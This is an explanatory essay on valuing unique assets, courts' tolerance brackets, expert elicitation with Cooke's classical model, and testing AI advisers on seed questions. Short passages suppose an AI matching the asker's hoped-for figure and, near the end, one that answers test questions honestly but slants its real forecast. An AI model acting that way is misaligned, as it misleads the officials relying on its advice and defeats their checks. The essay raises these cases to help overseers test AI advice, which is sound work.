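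## How appraisers value unique assets and how valuers are checked

Reference-class forecasting uses past cases without adjusting them and needs a fair number of them. Property appraisers, called valuers in Britain, often have only three or four comparable sales, so they adjust each sale price for differences from the building being valued. Some buildings have no near equivalent, but banks, courts and tax offices still need a figure for them. Regulators and judges have had to find ways to tell a competent valuation from a poor one without knowing the right answer.

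### Three ways to reach a figure

Suppose the council would have to buy an old customs house on the harbour front to build the tidal barrier on its site. The building has 2,000 square metres of floor space and a tenant who runs a concert hall and a restaurant there. No similar building has sold in the city for decades. An appraiser can value it in three ways (all the figures here are invented).

The first method is to compare sales. The appraiser finds the most similar properties that have sold and adjusts each sale price by the estimated effect of its differences from the customs house.

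| | Former brewery | Old railway station | Covered market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price per square metre | €3,000 | €2,400 | €3,600 |
| Rise in prices since the sale | +5% | +10% | 0% |
| Location | +10% | +15% | −5% |
| Condition | −5% | +5% | −10% |
| Total adjustment | +10% | +30% | −15% |
| Adjusted price per square metre | €3,300 | €3,120 | €3,060 |

The railway station stands in a poorer district than the customs house, so the appraiser adds 15% to the station's price to account for the harbour front. The covered market was in better repair than the customs house, so the appraiser takes 10% off the market's price. The appraiser gives the market the most weight because it needed the least adjustment, and settles on €3,100 per square metre, or €6.2 million for the customs house.

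The appraiser uses judgement at every step, from choosing the sales to setting the final weights. Sales data can support some of the adjustments. If two flats in the same block sell in the same month and differ only in that one has a balcony, the price gap suggests what a balcony is worth, but no such pair exists for a concert hall. Before adjustment, the highest price was 50% above the lowest, and afterwards only 8%. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the appraiser chose the adjustments and may have wanted the results to agree. If the station's location deserved no correction, its figure would fall to €2,760.

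The cost approach starts from what a buyer would have to spend on a substitute. Suppose the bare site is worth €1.5 million and a new building of the same size and use would cost €8 million. The appraiser deducts 40% from the building cost for age and wear, which leaves €4.8 million, or €6.3 million with the land. For a building from the 1880s, that 40% is largely the appraiser's opinion, and a deduction of 30% would raise the total to €7.1 million.

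Under the income approach, the appraiser divides the property's yearly net income by the yield, the yearly return that buyers of such property expect. The tenant pays €480,000 a year and the appraiser thinks buyers would want 6%, so the value is €8 million.

The appraiser now has to reconcile €6.2 million, €6.3 million and €8 million. Averaging them would give €6.8 million and hide any error, so it is better to look for the reason they differ. Under this lease, the owner pays €108,000 a year for repairs and insurance, but the appraiser had mistakenly used the gross rent. Using the net income of €372,000 lowers the third figure to €6.2 million.

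Comparing the approaches reveals an error only when the error affects them differently. If the customs house really has only 1,800 square metres, the first two figures are too high by about €0.6 million and €0.5 million, but they still roughly agree.

### A cross-check that missed a mistake

A dispute over farmland near Banbury, in Oxfordshire, reached the English Court of Appeal in 2025. *Rowland Phillip Bratt v Nigel Lawson Jones* (Vos, Baker and Snowden, 2025) describes the valuation in detail. A developer had an option to buy Bratt's land, which had planning permission for 82 homes, at 90% of its market value. The two sides could not agree on that value, so they appointed Jones as an independent valuer. Bratt's surveyor told Jones the land was worth £8 million, while the developer's surveyor put it at £1.766 million.

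Jones relied on one comparable sale, a similar site nearby. He added £795,000 to its price because its buyer had expected to spend that much on the site's particular problems. He then took the resulting figure for Bratt's land and deducted the equivalent costs there, along with the cost of extras such as more expensive chimneys, to reach £4.075 million. As a cross-check, he worked out what a developer could afford to pay for the land, given the cost of building the homes and the income from selling them. This came to about £3.63 million, which he took as support for his valuation.

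He had misread a report, however, and counted the extras twice in the cross-check. Without that mistake it would have come to between £4.56 million and £4.65 million. McBride (2025), in *Valuation negligence test clarified by Court of Appeal*, reports that Jones maintained the corrected figure would have supported his valuation too. (McBride works for the law firm that represented him.)

The mistaken cross-check was 11% below his main figure, and the correct one would have been 12% to 14% above it. If he would have accepted either, the cross-check had little chance of changing his mind. It would have been a stricter test if he had decided beforehand how large a gap would make him look for errors. Both calculations also used the same quantity surveyor's costs, so a mistake in those costs could have affected both.

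### Review by a second appraiser

A client who doubts a valuation can ask another appraiser to review it. In the United States, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) require the reviewer to judge whether the work is complete, accurate, adequate, relevant and reasonable. The reviewer may also give a separate opinion of the value, but must then meet the standards for a valuation too. The International Valuation Standards make a similar distinction between reviewing the process and reviewing the value. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), which regulates valuers in Britain and many other countries, incorporates the international standards into its own rules.

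For the customs house, a reviewer would measure the floor, read the lease, look for sales the appraiser left out and ask what supports the 15% for location. These checks should catch both the wrong floor area and the gross rent. They are less likely to catch an assumption the whole profession shares, since the reviewer probably trained in the same methods.

### The tolerance bracket

When a client sues a valuer for negligence, an English court first compares the valuation with its own view of the correct value on the valuation date, which it forms using expert evidence. It allows a margin on either side of that value, which lawyers call the bracket. The usual guide to the bracket's width is a 2010 case, K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels. As New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2010) summarises the case, the margin may be as low as 5% either way for a standard home, is usually 10% for a one-off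 property, and could be 15% or higher for a property with exceptional features.

That case concerned English hotels with unusual leases. According to Estates Gazette's *K/S Lincoln and others v CB Richard Ellis Hotels Ltd*, the rent could rise with the hotels' turnover, but earlier shortfalls might delay any increase for years. The valuer ignored this possible delay when forecasting the increases. The judge criticised the method but dismissed the claim because the valuations fell within the 10% bracket. The judge also refused to apply the bracket to the yield, because a small change in yield can change the value a lot. In the customs house example, a yield of 5.5% instead of 6% would raise the value by 9%.

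The percentages come from what valuers have told judges. Vos and his fellow judges trace them to a 1977 case in which the defendants' expert witness and the surveyor whose valuation was in dispute gave the figures of 10% and about 15%. The other side's advisers did not object. In some later cases with wider brackets, the experts on both sides had agreed on the number. Vos and his fellow judges therefore treat the width of the bracket as a question of fact to be decided in each case.

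In the Banbury dispute, the trial judge put the correct value at £4,746,860 and the bracket at between 10% and 15%. The only expert evidence on the bracket's width came from Jones's witness, who supported 15%. Jones's figure was 14.15% too low, so Bratt lost. The judge indicated that Jones would probably have been liable for £495,000 if the figure had fallen outside the bracket.

A valuation inside the bracket is one that a competent valuer could have reached, but it may still be wrong, and the person who produced it may not have been competent. In a passage that Gatehouse Chambers' *Bratt v Jones [2025]* (2025) quotes, the judge in K/S Lincoln acknowledged that a valuer might choose badly unsuitable comparables, then make an arithmetical error that happens to cancel the first mistake, and escape liability through luck.

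If a valuer's figure falls outside the bracket, the client must also show that the valuer worked in a way that no respectable body of professional opinion would accept, which lawyers call the Bolam test. A careful valuer can miss the bracket, for example by reasonably relying on wrong information from someone else. The court's "correct" value is the figure that a reasonable valuer would most likely have given at the time, not the price from a later sale. If the whole profession overestimates prices during a boom, the bracket will therefore be centred on an overestimate.

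Gregson (2026), in *Negligent Valuations and the Margin for Error*, argues that courts should judge valuers by their method and treat the resulting valuation only as evidence of it. A client would rightly complain about a valuer who drew a number from a hat, even if the number fell inside the bracket. The present rule also means that two equally careless valuers can differ by a penny and only one of them be liable. Gregson grants that a fixed bracket makes it easier to predict who will win, though courts still have to decide the correct value and the bracket's width. The Court of Appeal also expressed doubts about the rule but left it in place.

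People who oversee AI systems have particular reason to agree with Gregson. A language model trained on thousands of valuations could produce a believable figure for the customs house while using no facts about the building except its size and address. Checking only whether the figure is plausible would not reveal this.

### How far valuers differ, and from what

Valuers differ enough to suggest that the courts' margins are tight. Hutchison, MacGregor and colleagues (1996) had firms across the United Kingdom value the same commercial properties. On average, a valuation was a little under 10% away from the mean for that property, so many competent firms must have been further away. This variation between judgements of the same case, which researchers call noise, does not show whether the mean was right.

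Later sales provide a partial check on the accuracy of appraisals. Cannon and Cole (2011) examined about 25 years of American commercial property sales and found that appraisals differed from the sale price two quarters later by an average of more than 12%, in either direction. The appraisals tended to be too low in rising markets and too high in falling ones. Reliance on past sales would explain this pattern, and a reviewer who consults the same sales will also lag behind the market. Some of the gap may not be the appraisers' fault, since prices move in six months and a single buyer may overpay.

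The client's wishes also affect valuations. In the Banbury case, the seller's surveyor valued the property at more than four times the figure given by the buyer's surveyor. A gap was to be expected because they were arguing a case, but there are signs of influence in routine work too. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015) studied appraisals for American home purchases, where the appraiser normally knows the price the buyer has agreed to pay. About 30% of the appraisals matched that price exactly, and fewer than 10% were below it. A low appraisal can block the loan, which neither the buyer nor the seller usually wants.

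Language models' answers also tend to match the views of the person asking. If the council's officials mention that they hope to get the customs house for €5 million, the valuation may well come out close to that. They would learn more by withholding the figure, or by asking again as if they were the owner and comparing the two answers.

### Automated valuation models

Mortgage lenders have long used automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price statistically from sales and property records. Six US federal agencies issued a quality-control rule for these models in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. Lenders that use such models to value a borrower's main home must have controls that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data and seek to avoid conflicts of interest. They must also test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination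 law. The rule sets no maximum error, and lenders decide how to meet its requirements.

Random testing suits ordinary homes, which sell in large numbers, but it can miss poor performance on unusual ones. Suppose a lender tests a model on 10,000 sales, of which 100 are converted chapels, lighthouses and the like. Even if the model is wrong by 40% on all 100, the median error will barely change. The lender would have to test the unusual homes separately, and might have too few to learn much.

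Published accuracy figures can also depend on information that is missing for a one-off asset. Zillow, an American property website, has reported a median error of about 2% for homes on the market and about 7% for other homes. A home on the market has an asking price, which the model can use, but the customs house has none. Under the International Valuation Standards, a model cannot produce a compliant valuation without a valuer's professional judgement.

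### Two AI verdicts on one painting

In 2023, two AI systems produced opposite results on whether Raphael painted the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Virgin and Child. Its owners had been trying to identify the artist for some forty years. The University of Bradford's *Mystery portrait is “undoubtedly” Raphael masterpiece, according to new scientific analysis* describes the first analysis, in which the computer scientist Hassan Ugail used facial recognition to compare the painting with Raphael's Sistine Madonna. The Madonnas' faces were 97% similar and the children's 86%, and the researchers counted anything above 75% as identical. They concluded that the two paintings were undoubtedly by the same artist.

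Art Recognition, a Swiss company that sells AI authentication, then ran its own model. Art Recognition's *Raphael* reports an 85% probability that the painting is not by Raphael. The model analyses brushstrokes, colour and the placement of objects as well as faces. The company's founder, Carina Popovici, told The Art Newspaper (2023) that it had worked from an image available online.

The 97% measures the similarity between two faces, while the 85% is a probability about who painted the picture. Developers train facial recognition to ignore differences in lighting, angle and image quality so that it can match two photographs of one person. A careful copy of the Sistine Madonna should therefore score highly too. To use the score as evidence, an overseer would need to know how often copies reach 97%. If 90% of genuine Raphaels and 80% of good copies reached it, the likelihood ratio would be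 only 1.1 to 1 in Raphael's favour. Popovici writes in *Two A.I. Models Produced Different Results When Authenticating a Raphael Painting* that Ugail acknowledged not having tested known copies or other artists' Madonnas.

Art Recognition's 85% is at least an answer to the right question, but it also needs checking. The company says it trained the model on more than 100 images, including imitations of Raphael's Madonnas. But few disputes over who painted a picture end in proof, so it is hard to tell whether the model is well calibrated on them.

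Both sides had something to gain. The Bradford paper's four authors included the honorary secretary and the honorary scientific adviser of the trust that owned the painting. Popovici's company competes for authentication work. An overseer who saw only one of the reports would have had a precise percentage and no sign that another method could give the opposite answer.

The art trade has since sided with the doubters. Busiakiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Raphael on the block* that the London auction house Roseberys listed the painting in February 2026 as "After Raphael", with an estimate of £8,000 to £12,000. The catalogue mentioned a further Bradford comparison with 32 authentic paintings, which gave a similarity of 99%, but described the work as generally accepted to be a later copy. This description is expert opinion rather than ground truth, and the de Brécy Trust still cites Ugail's conclusion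 on its website.

### Using these methods on policy advice

Appraisers eventually correct their errors by comparing appraisals with market prices. If buyers keep paying less for converted warehouses than their appraised value, appraisers can change their adjustments. Nobody buys or sells a city's decision to build a barrier now instead of in ten years, so errors in valuing that decision could persist indefinitely.

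The council can still estimate one figure in several ways, as appraisers do. It could ask the AI to estimate the barrier's benefits from how much more people pay for homes behind barriers elsewhere, from the cost of getting the same protection by raising the quays, and from the flood damage avoided each year. If two of the estimates were about €6 billion and the third €11 billion, the council could start by asking why the third was so much higher. Agreement would be less informative, because the second and third estimates would probably rely on the same sea-level forecast.

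Adjustment tables should also work well for AI recommendations. When the AI cites a foreign barrier as a precedent, the council can require it to list each difference between the two harbours, the size of the correction, and the evidence for it. An engineer can challenge a 15% correction for softer ground more easily than a claim that the two sites are broadly similar.

An equivalent of the bracket is much harder to find, because the courts rely on a profession that already has a view of competent work. Engineers have such a view for steel gates, but no profession has settled how to choose between building now and waiting. The council could ask ten AI systems and use the range of their answers as a bracket, but the systems' shared training data could make that range too narrow.

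The council would have to write its own standard of competent work before it sees the advice. The standard could require an AI to warn when an estimate is less reliable than usual, and to explain why its figures for a tidal barrier deserve less trust than its figures for a road. This requirement has a precedent in an English case, Merivale Moore v Strutt & Parker, which the Court of Appeal decided around 2000. The valuer of an unusual London property was liable for estimating its yield without giving such a warning.

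## Testing advisers on questions with known answers

The council won't know until 2060 how often the barrier's gates close, but it can ask the same AI to predict next month's highest tide and then check the answer against the tide gauge. If the AI does well on many such questions, the council has some reason to trust its forecast for 2060. This inference relies on the transfer assumption, that an adviser who does well on checkable questions will also do well on the uncheckable one. Researchers have worked out the details of such tests in structured expert elicitation, a family of procedures for turning experts' opinions into probabilities.

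### Asking experts for numbers

Analysts turn to experts when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a safety study of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of such quantities. The experts' answers are hard to check later. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that people consult experts because observations are missing, and that those observations usually stay missing.

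The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed one of the oldest procedures, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts write down their estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. Three rounds typically take three to four months. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings the experts together. They first make private judgements, then discuss their differences and settle on one probability distribution that an impartial listener might reasonably hold. In IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", the experts make private estimates before and after a discussion, and the analyst averages the second set.

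These procedures can clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only one expert has. But a group can agree and still be wrong, and a plain average gives the worst expert as much influence as the best.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing experts and weighting their judgments by the results. By 2006, analysts had used the resulting method, known as the classical model, in 45 commissioned studies.

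Each expert answers seed questions and questions about the targets, the quantities the decision depends on. For every question, the expert gives three figures called quantiles. The expert thinks the answer has a 5% chance of falling below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. For the cost of a quay repair, an expert might give 40, 50 and 60 million euros.

The three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions about 5% of the answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. The model's measure of calibration, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy, compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

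T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where the sum runs over the four bins. T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The analyst then uses a standard statistical curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. That probability, a p-value, is the expert's score, so a higher score is better.

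Suppose the answers to ten seed questions fall in adviser A's four bins in shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Then

T = 2 × 10 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 0.667) ≈ 6.2,

and the p-value is about 0.10. A perfectly calibrated adviser would do this badly about one time in ten, so the test gives only weak grounds for suspicion, even though A's 90% ranges missed four answers out of ten. With twenty questions and the same shares, T doubles and the p-value drops to about 0.006. A short test therefore separates a mediocre adviser from a good one poorly. It can still expose gross overconfidence: if A's ranges had missed six of the ten answers, three on each side, the score would have been about 0.002.

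An expert could do well on this test with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst sets a background range, which runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. If bin k covers a fraction rₖ of this range, the information score is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

averaged over the seed questions. Suppose the background range for the quay repair is 0 to 100 million euros. A's figures of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Adviser B, who says 20, 50 and 80, scores only 0.23.

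An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy multiplied by their information. The figures in the table hold if both advisers give ranges of these relative widths on every question, and if the shares of answers falling in B's bins are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Statistical accuracy, 10 questions | 0.10 | 0.83 |
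| Weight, 10 questions | 38% | 62% |
| Statistical accuracy, 20 questions | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| Weight, 20 questions | 5% | 95% |

The advisers have the same habits in both tests, but the longer test removes nearly all of A's influence. Accuracy scores can differ far more than information scores, which seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. In the 33 elicitations that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

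The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. According to Colson and Cooke, the cut-off makes the weights strictly proper in the long run, meaning that experts maximize their expected weight by stating what they really believe. Critics object that the accuracy score is not itself a proper scoring rule and that the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst picks.

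Finally, the analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probabilities for the targets. Suppose A gives a 5% chance that the sea will rise more than 40 centimetres by 2060, and B gives 30%. With the weights from the ten-question test, the pooled chance is about 20%.

Some analysts average the quantiles instead, which can produce a badly overconfident forecast. If one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, the averaged range is 45 to 55, where neither expert expects the answer to be. In 18 of the 33 elicitations, these forecasts were calibrated poorly enough to fail the accuracy test at the usual 5% threshold.

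### Choosing the seed questions

Hanea and Nane (2021) write in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best seed questions come from the same field as the target question and have answers that will appear soon after the test. Such questions are often unavailable, so analysts usually settle for past facts from the same field, provided the experts haven't seen them, or for future facts from a neighbouring field. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

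Hanea and Nane describe an elicitation about a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked experts about the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Hanea and Nane add that researchers don't yet know how well experts can transfer their knowledge between such fields.

The barrier forecast draws on several fields, and the council would need seed questions from each. It could ask for the highest reading on the harbour gauge next month, the number of times a foreign barrier will close this winter, and the lowest bid for a dredging contract whose tenders the port authority will open in six weeks. An AI that passed only the questions about contracts would give the council little evidence of how well it understands tides.

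### Whether the weighting works

Colson and Cooke's 33 elicitations took place between 2006 and 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions in each. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one when the researchers scored both on the questions that had set the weights. That comparison favours performance weighting, so they also held some questions back. In a study with ten seed questions, they calculated the weights from eight, scored the pooled forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

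Performance weighting did better on the held-out questions in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. But the combined score for performance weighting was typically 1.4 times as high as for equal weighting, down from 3.4 times on the original questions.

The advantage also came entirely from informativeness. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about three-quarters as high. A city that will build one barrier and has no reserves might reasonably prefer the equal-weighted forecast, which is wider and better calibrated, even though its combined score is lower.

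Earlier researchers had held out one question at a time, with mixed results, and one analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference between the methods. Colson and Cooke argue that holding out single questions biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and the pooled chance of heads should be 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the pool gives the missing head only a 32% chance.

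Cooke invented the method that this study defends, but the more important limitation is that all the held-out questions were seed questions. Hardly any of the answers to the target questions had become known, so the researchers could not check the forecasts against them. They found that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same set. Anyone using the method still has to assume that these experts also do well on the target questions.

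### Elicitation on ice sheets and sea level

The AI's forecast of gate closures depends on how fast the sea rises, and the contribution from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets is among the hardest to predict. In one of the 33 elicitations, ten ice-sheet experts answered 11 seed questions. On these questions, the performance-weighted forecast had a combined score of 0.62, against 0.25 for the equal-weighted forecast. Its scores were identical to those of the best single expert, which suggests this person received all the weight. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted forecast scored 12% lower than the equal-weighted one. The apparent gain may have come from relying on someone who happened to do well on those 11 questions.

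Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a larger elicitation of 22 experts in 2019. For each ice sheet, the experts gave quantiles for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, at dates from 2050 to 2300, under low and high warming. Lorenz and Fritz combined the answers of 14 of these experts, weighting them equally. Under high warming, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by about 120 millimetres by 2050, compared with 2000 to 2010. Bamber's team weighted the experts by performance and got a similar median.

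A council could use such a study to examine the AI's advice. If the AI's forecast for 2060 assumed that the ice sheets would add only 50 millimetres to sea level, the council could ask why that was so much lower than the experts' figure, and how using the experts' figure would change the 70% chance of frequent closures.

### Seed questions with a common cause

The classical model's p-value assumes that the seed questions are independent. Suppose the council asks about next month's highest tide at twenty gauges along the same coast. One unexpected storm could push all twenty answers above a well-calibrated adviser's upper figures and make the adviser look incompetent.

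*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) proposes several corrections. The simplest replaces the number of questions with the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the twenty gauges are equivalent to only ten independent questions, adviser A's score rises from 0.006 back to 0.10.

In simulations with 100 strongly related questions, the uncorrected test failed 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to fail 5%. If the underlying correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would. AI systems can answer thousands of seed questions with little effort, so an overseer could easily mistake a huge set of related questions for a thorough test.

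Calleo estimated how much information was lost because seed questions were linked in three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets. The panels' 21, 18 and 20 questions carried as much information as about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, although these figures depended on how Calleo modelled the links. In the political violence panel, all 15 experts had uncorrected accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the classical model gave one of them 98% of the weight. The weights show only how well the experts did relative to one another, so an overseer should also check whether any of them did well.

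No correction based only on the experts' answers can fully separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. If every true value turns out higher than the experts expected, they may have been unlucky once, or they may always estimate too low. Past records of how the quantities moved together would help to distinguish the two. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected scores measured calibration more fairly but did not improve the pooled forecasts.

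Studies that hold out seed questions have the same problem. When related questions fall on both sides of the split, experts who happened to anticipate a surprise that affected those questions do well on both sides. Colson and Cooke did not keep related questions on the same side, so their results may overstate how well performance on one set predicts performance on another.

### Language models as experts

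Getting estimates from language models costs far less than getting them from people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed using language models to estimate the risks of AI. Some participants worried that nobody had shown the method to be valid. There was also strong interest in testing it, because few people understand both AI and the fields where AI might do harm.

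Models give ranges that are much too narrow, a well-documented weakness. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have read them. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently help, and in a small preliminary test, web search made two of the more accurate models worse. These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

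Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It uses questions with known answers to measure how far a model's estimates tend to be from the truth, relative to the width of the model's ranges. Suppose the distance is at most 1.8 widths in 95% of cases. If the model estimates 40%, with a range of 38% to 42%, the range is 4 points wide, so the corrected range extends 7.2 points on either side of the estimate, from about 33% to 47%. For most models and topics, the corrected ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time.

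The method needs at least 19 known answers to guarantee a 95% range, because the chance that a new error is no bigger than the largest of n earlier ones is n/(n + 1), which reaches 95% when n is 19. The guarantee also requires the new question to resemble a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. The council could correct the AI's ranges for dredging costs with this method, but the guarantee would not extend to its ranges for gate closures in 2060.

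Lorenz and Fritz built Delphi panels from language models. Five instances of a model each play a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another instance summarises their estimates and reasons, and the five then revise their answers.

To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used three benchmarks of AI hacking ability. They hid one AI system's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results and descriptions of all the systems. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels answered only once, so this test doesn't show whether revising the answers helps.

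Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels Bamber's questions about ice sheets. The GPT-5.1 panel finished in 24 minutes and cost about $17. For 2050 under high warming, both AI panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure. For 2300, the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody knows yet which panel was closest, but a council that consulted only one AI panel would not have seen how much the answer depended on the choice of model.

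Giving one model five roles does little to create five independent experts. In a separate exercise on ransomware, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 points after the panel saw the summary. Estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 points after the summary. Close agreement at the end of such a panel is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the answer is.

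The summary can spread a mistake. The instructions for the ransomware exercise listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The question was about the first figure, but its wording was ambiguous, and four of the five members of each model's panel multiplied the two to get about $165,000. On the Claude panel, the one member that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed that it was unusually high. The final estimates alone would not have revealed the cause, which Lorenz and Fritz found in the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, all the panellists used the right figure.

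### Weighting several models

A council that consults several AI systems could weight them by their answers to seed questions. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tested a simplified version of Cooke's idea on multiple-choice questions. Their version weights each model in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on the seed questions, with no p-value, information score or cut-off. A model that always assigned 80% probability to the right answer would get twice the weight of one that always assigned it 40%.

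Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and the rest as targets. On the harder of two benchmarks, a weighted pool of seven models of mixed quality answered 87.8% of the targets correctly, compared with 83.8% for a plain average. The best single model got 88.0%, so the weighted pool was no more accurate than that model alone. But the pool gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

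Weighting by subject was more useful when some advisers had a hidden weakness. The researchers combined three real models with five artificial experts that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. With a plain average, the group answered 67% of the economics questions correctly. This rose to 85% with weights based on all subjects and to 89% with weights based on economics questions alone.

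The seeds and targets came from the same benchmark, so the experiment tested transfer only between very similar questions. Even so, it gives the council a reason to score each field separately, because an AI with an excellent overall score could still be unreliable on sea level.

### Designing a test for an AI adviser

Seed questions about the past are reasonable for human experts who haven't read the reports containing the answers. A language model may have read many such reports in training, in which case its answers would show what it remembers instead of how well it estimates. The safest seed questions have answers that don't exist yet, such as next month's tides. Questions about confidential records are the next best choice, if the AI has no access to those records.

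If the council has to use published facts, it can check for memorised answers as Lorenz and Fritz did. They asked the models for success rates on one benchmark without showing them any other results. The errors were 13 to 19 points, compared with less than 5 points when the models could see the other results, so memory alone could not explain the panels' accuracy. They also looked separately at results published after the models' training data ended, and the errors were only slightly larger.

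Seed questions also tend to be easier than the target, because questions that can be answered soon usually concern familiar conditions. On one of the hacking benchmarks, the panels made their largest errors about a system that outperformed every other they had seen. A forecast for 2060 similarly goes beyond the known range. The council could ask the AI about tides and prices one month, six months and two years ahead to see how quickly its performance declines. If its 90% ranges contained 88% of the answers at one month but only 60% at two years, the council should expect worse for 2060, though it could not calculate how much worse.

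An AI may also treat a test differently from a real request. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop that raised this concern about AI benchmarks in general. A system that favoured building the barrier for reasons unrelated to the evidence could answer every question about tides honestly and still slant its forecast for the barrier. Mixing the seed questions with the real ones, in the same format, makes them harder to tell apart, but the AI may still easily recognise a question about a 4-billion-euro barrier.

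Even a perfect set of seed questions would test only the forecasts behind the recommendation, not the judgment that building now is better than waiting. Hanea and Nane warn against assuming that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depended on each other. The recommendation to build now requires both skills because it depends on how sea level, construction costs and flood damage will change together.

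## Track records, replays of past decisions and early indicators

A test with seed questions takes months, and its result depends on which questions the council picks. The council can get some evidence sooner from forecasting contests, which publish AI systems' results on hundreds of other questions, and from archives, whose files on past decisions it could give to the AI. Once building starts, the council can compare early signs, such as construction bids, with the AI's forecasts. None of this evidence measures the barrier's outcome in 2060, so the council has to judge how relevant each kind is to that outcome.

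### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are the usual human standard for judging AI forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave that name to people who finished in about the top 2% of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011. ForecastBench, a contest run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on questions about the future, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

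Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). An earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had put the humans ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026. That gap was not trivial, since a forecaster who knew every true probability would lose the same amount by misstating each one by 13 percentage points.

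A computer generates half of the contest's questions from data series such as share prices. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets and similar sites and more often require judgement about novel events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. The superforecasters' score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

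Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was about 20 points. The latest gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it gives no reason to think either team was better.

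These results come from the best AI systems. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI, and a team of all 274 AI entrants lost to the professionals by 12 points. Most of the leading systems are specialised for forecasting, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind them. The council therefore needs the track record of the exact system and configuration it plans to use.

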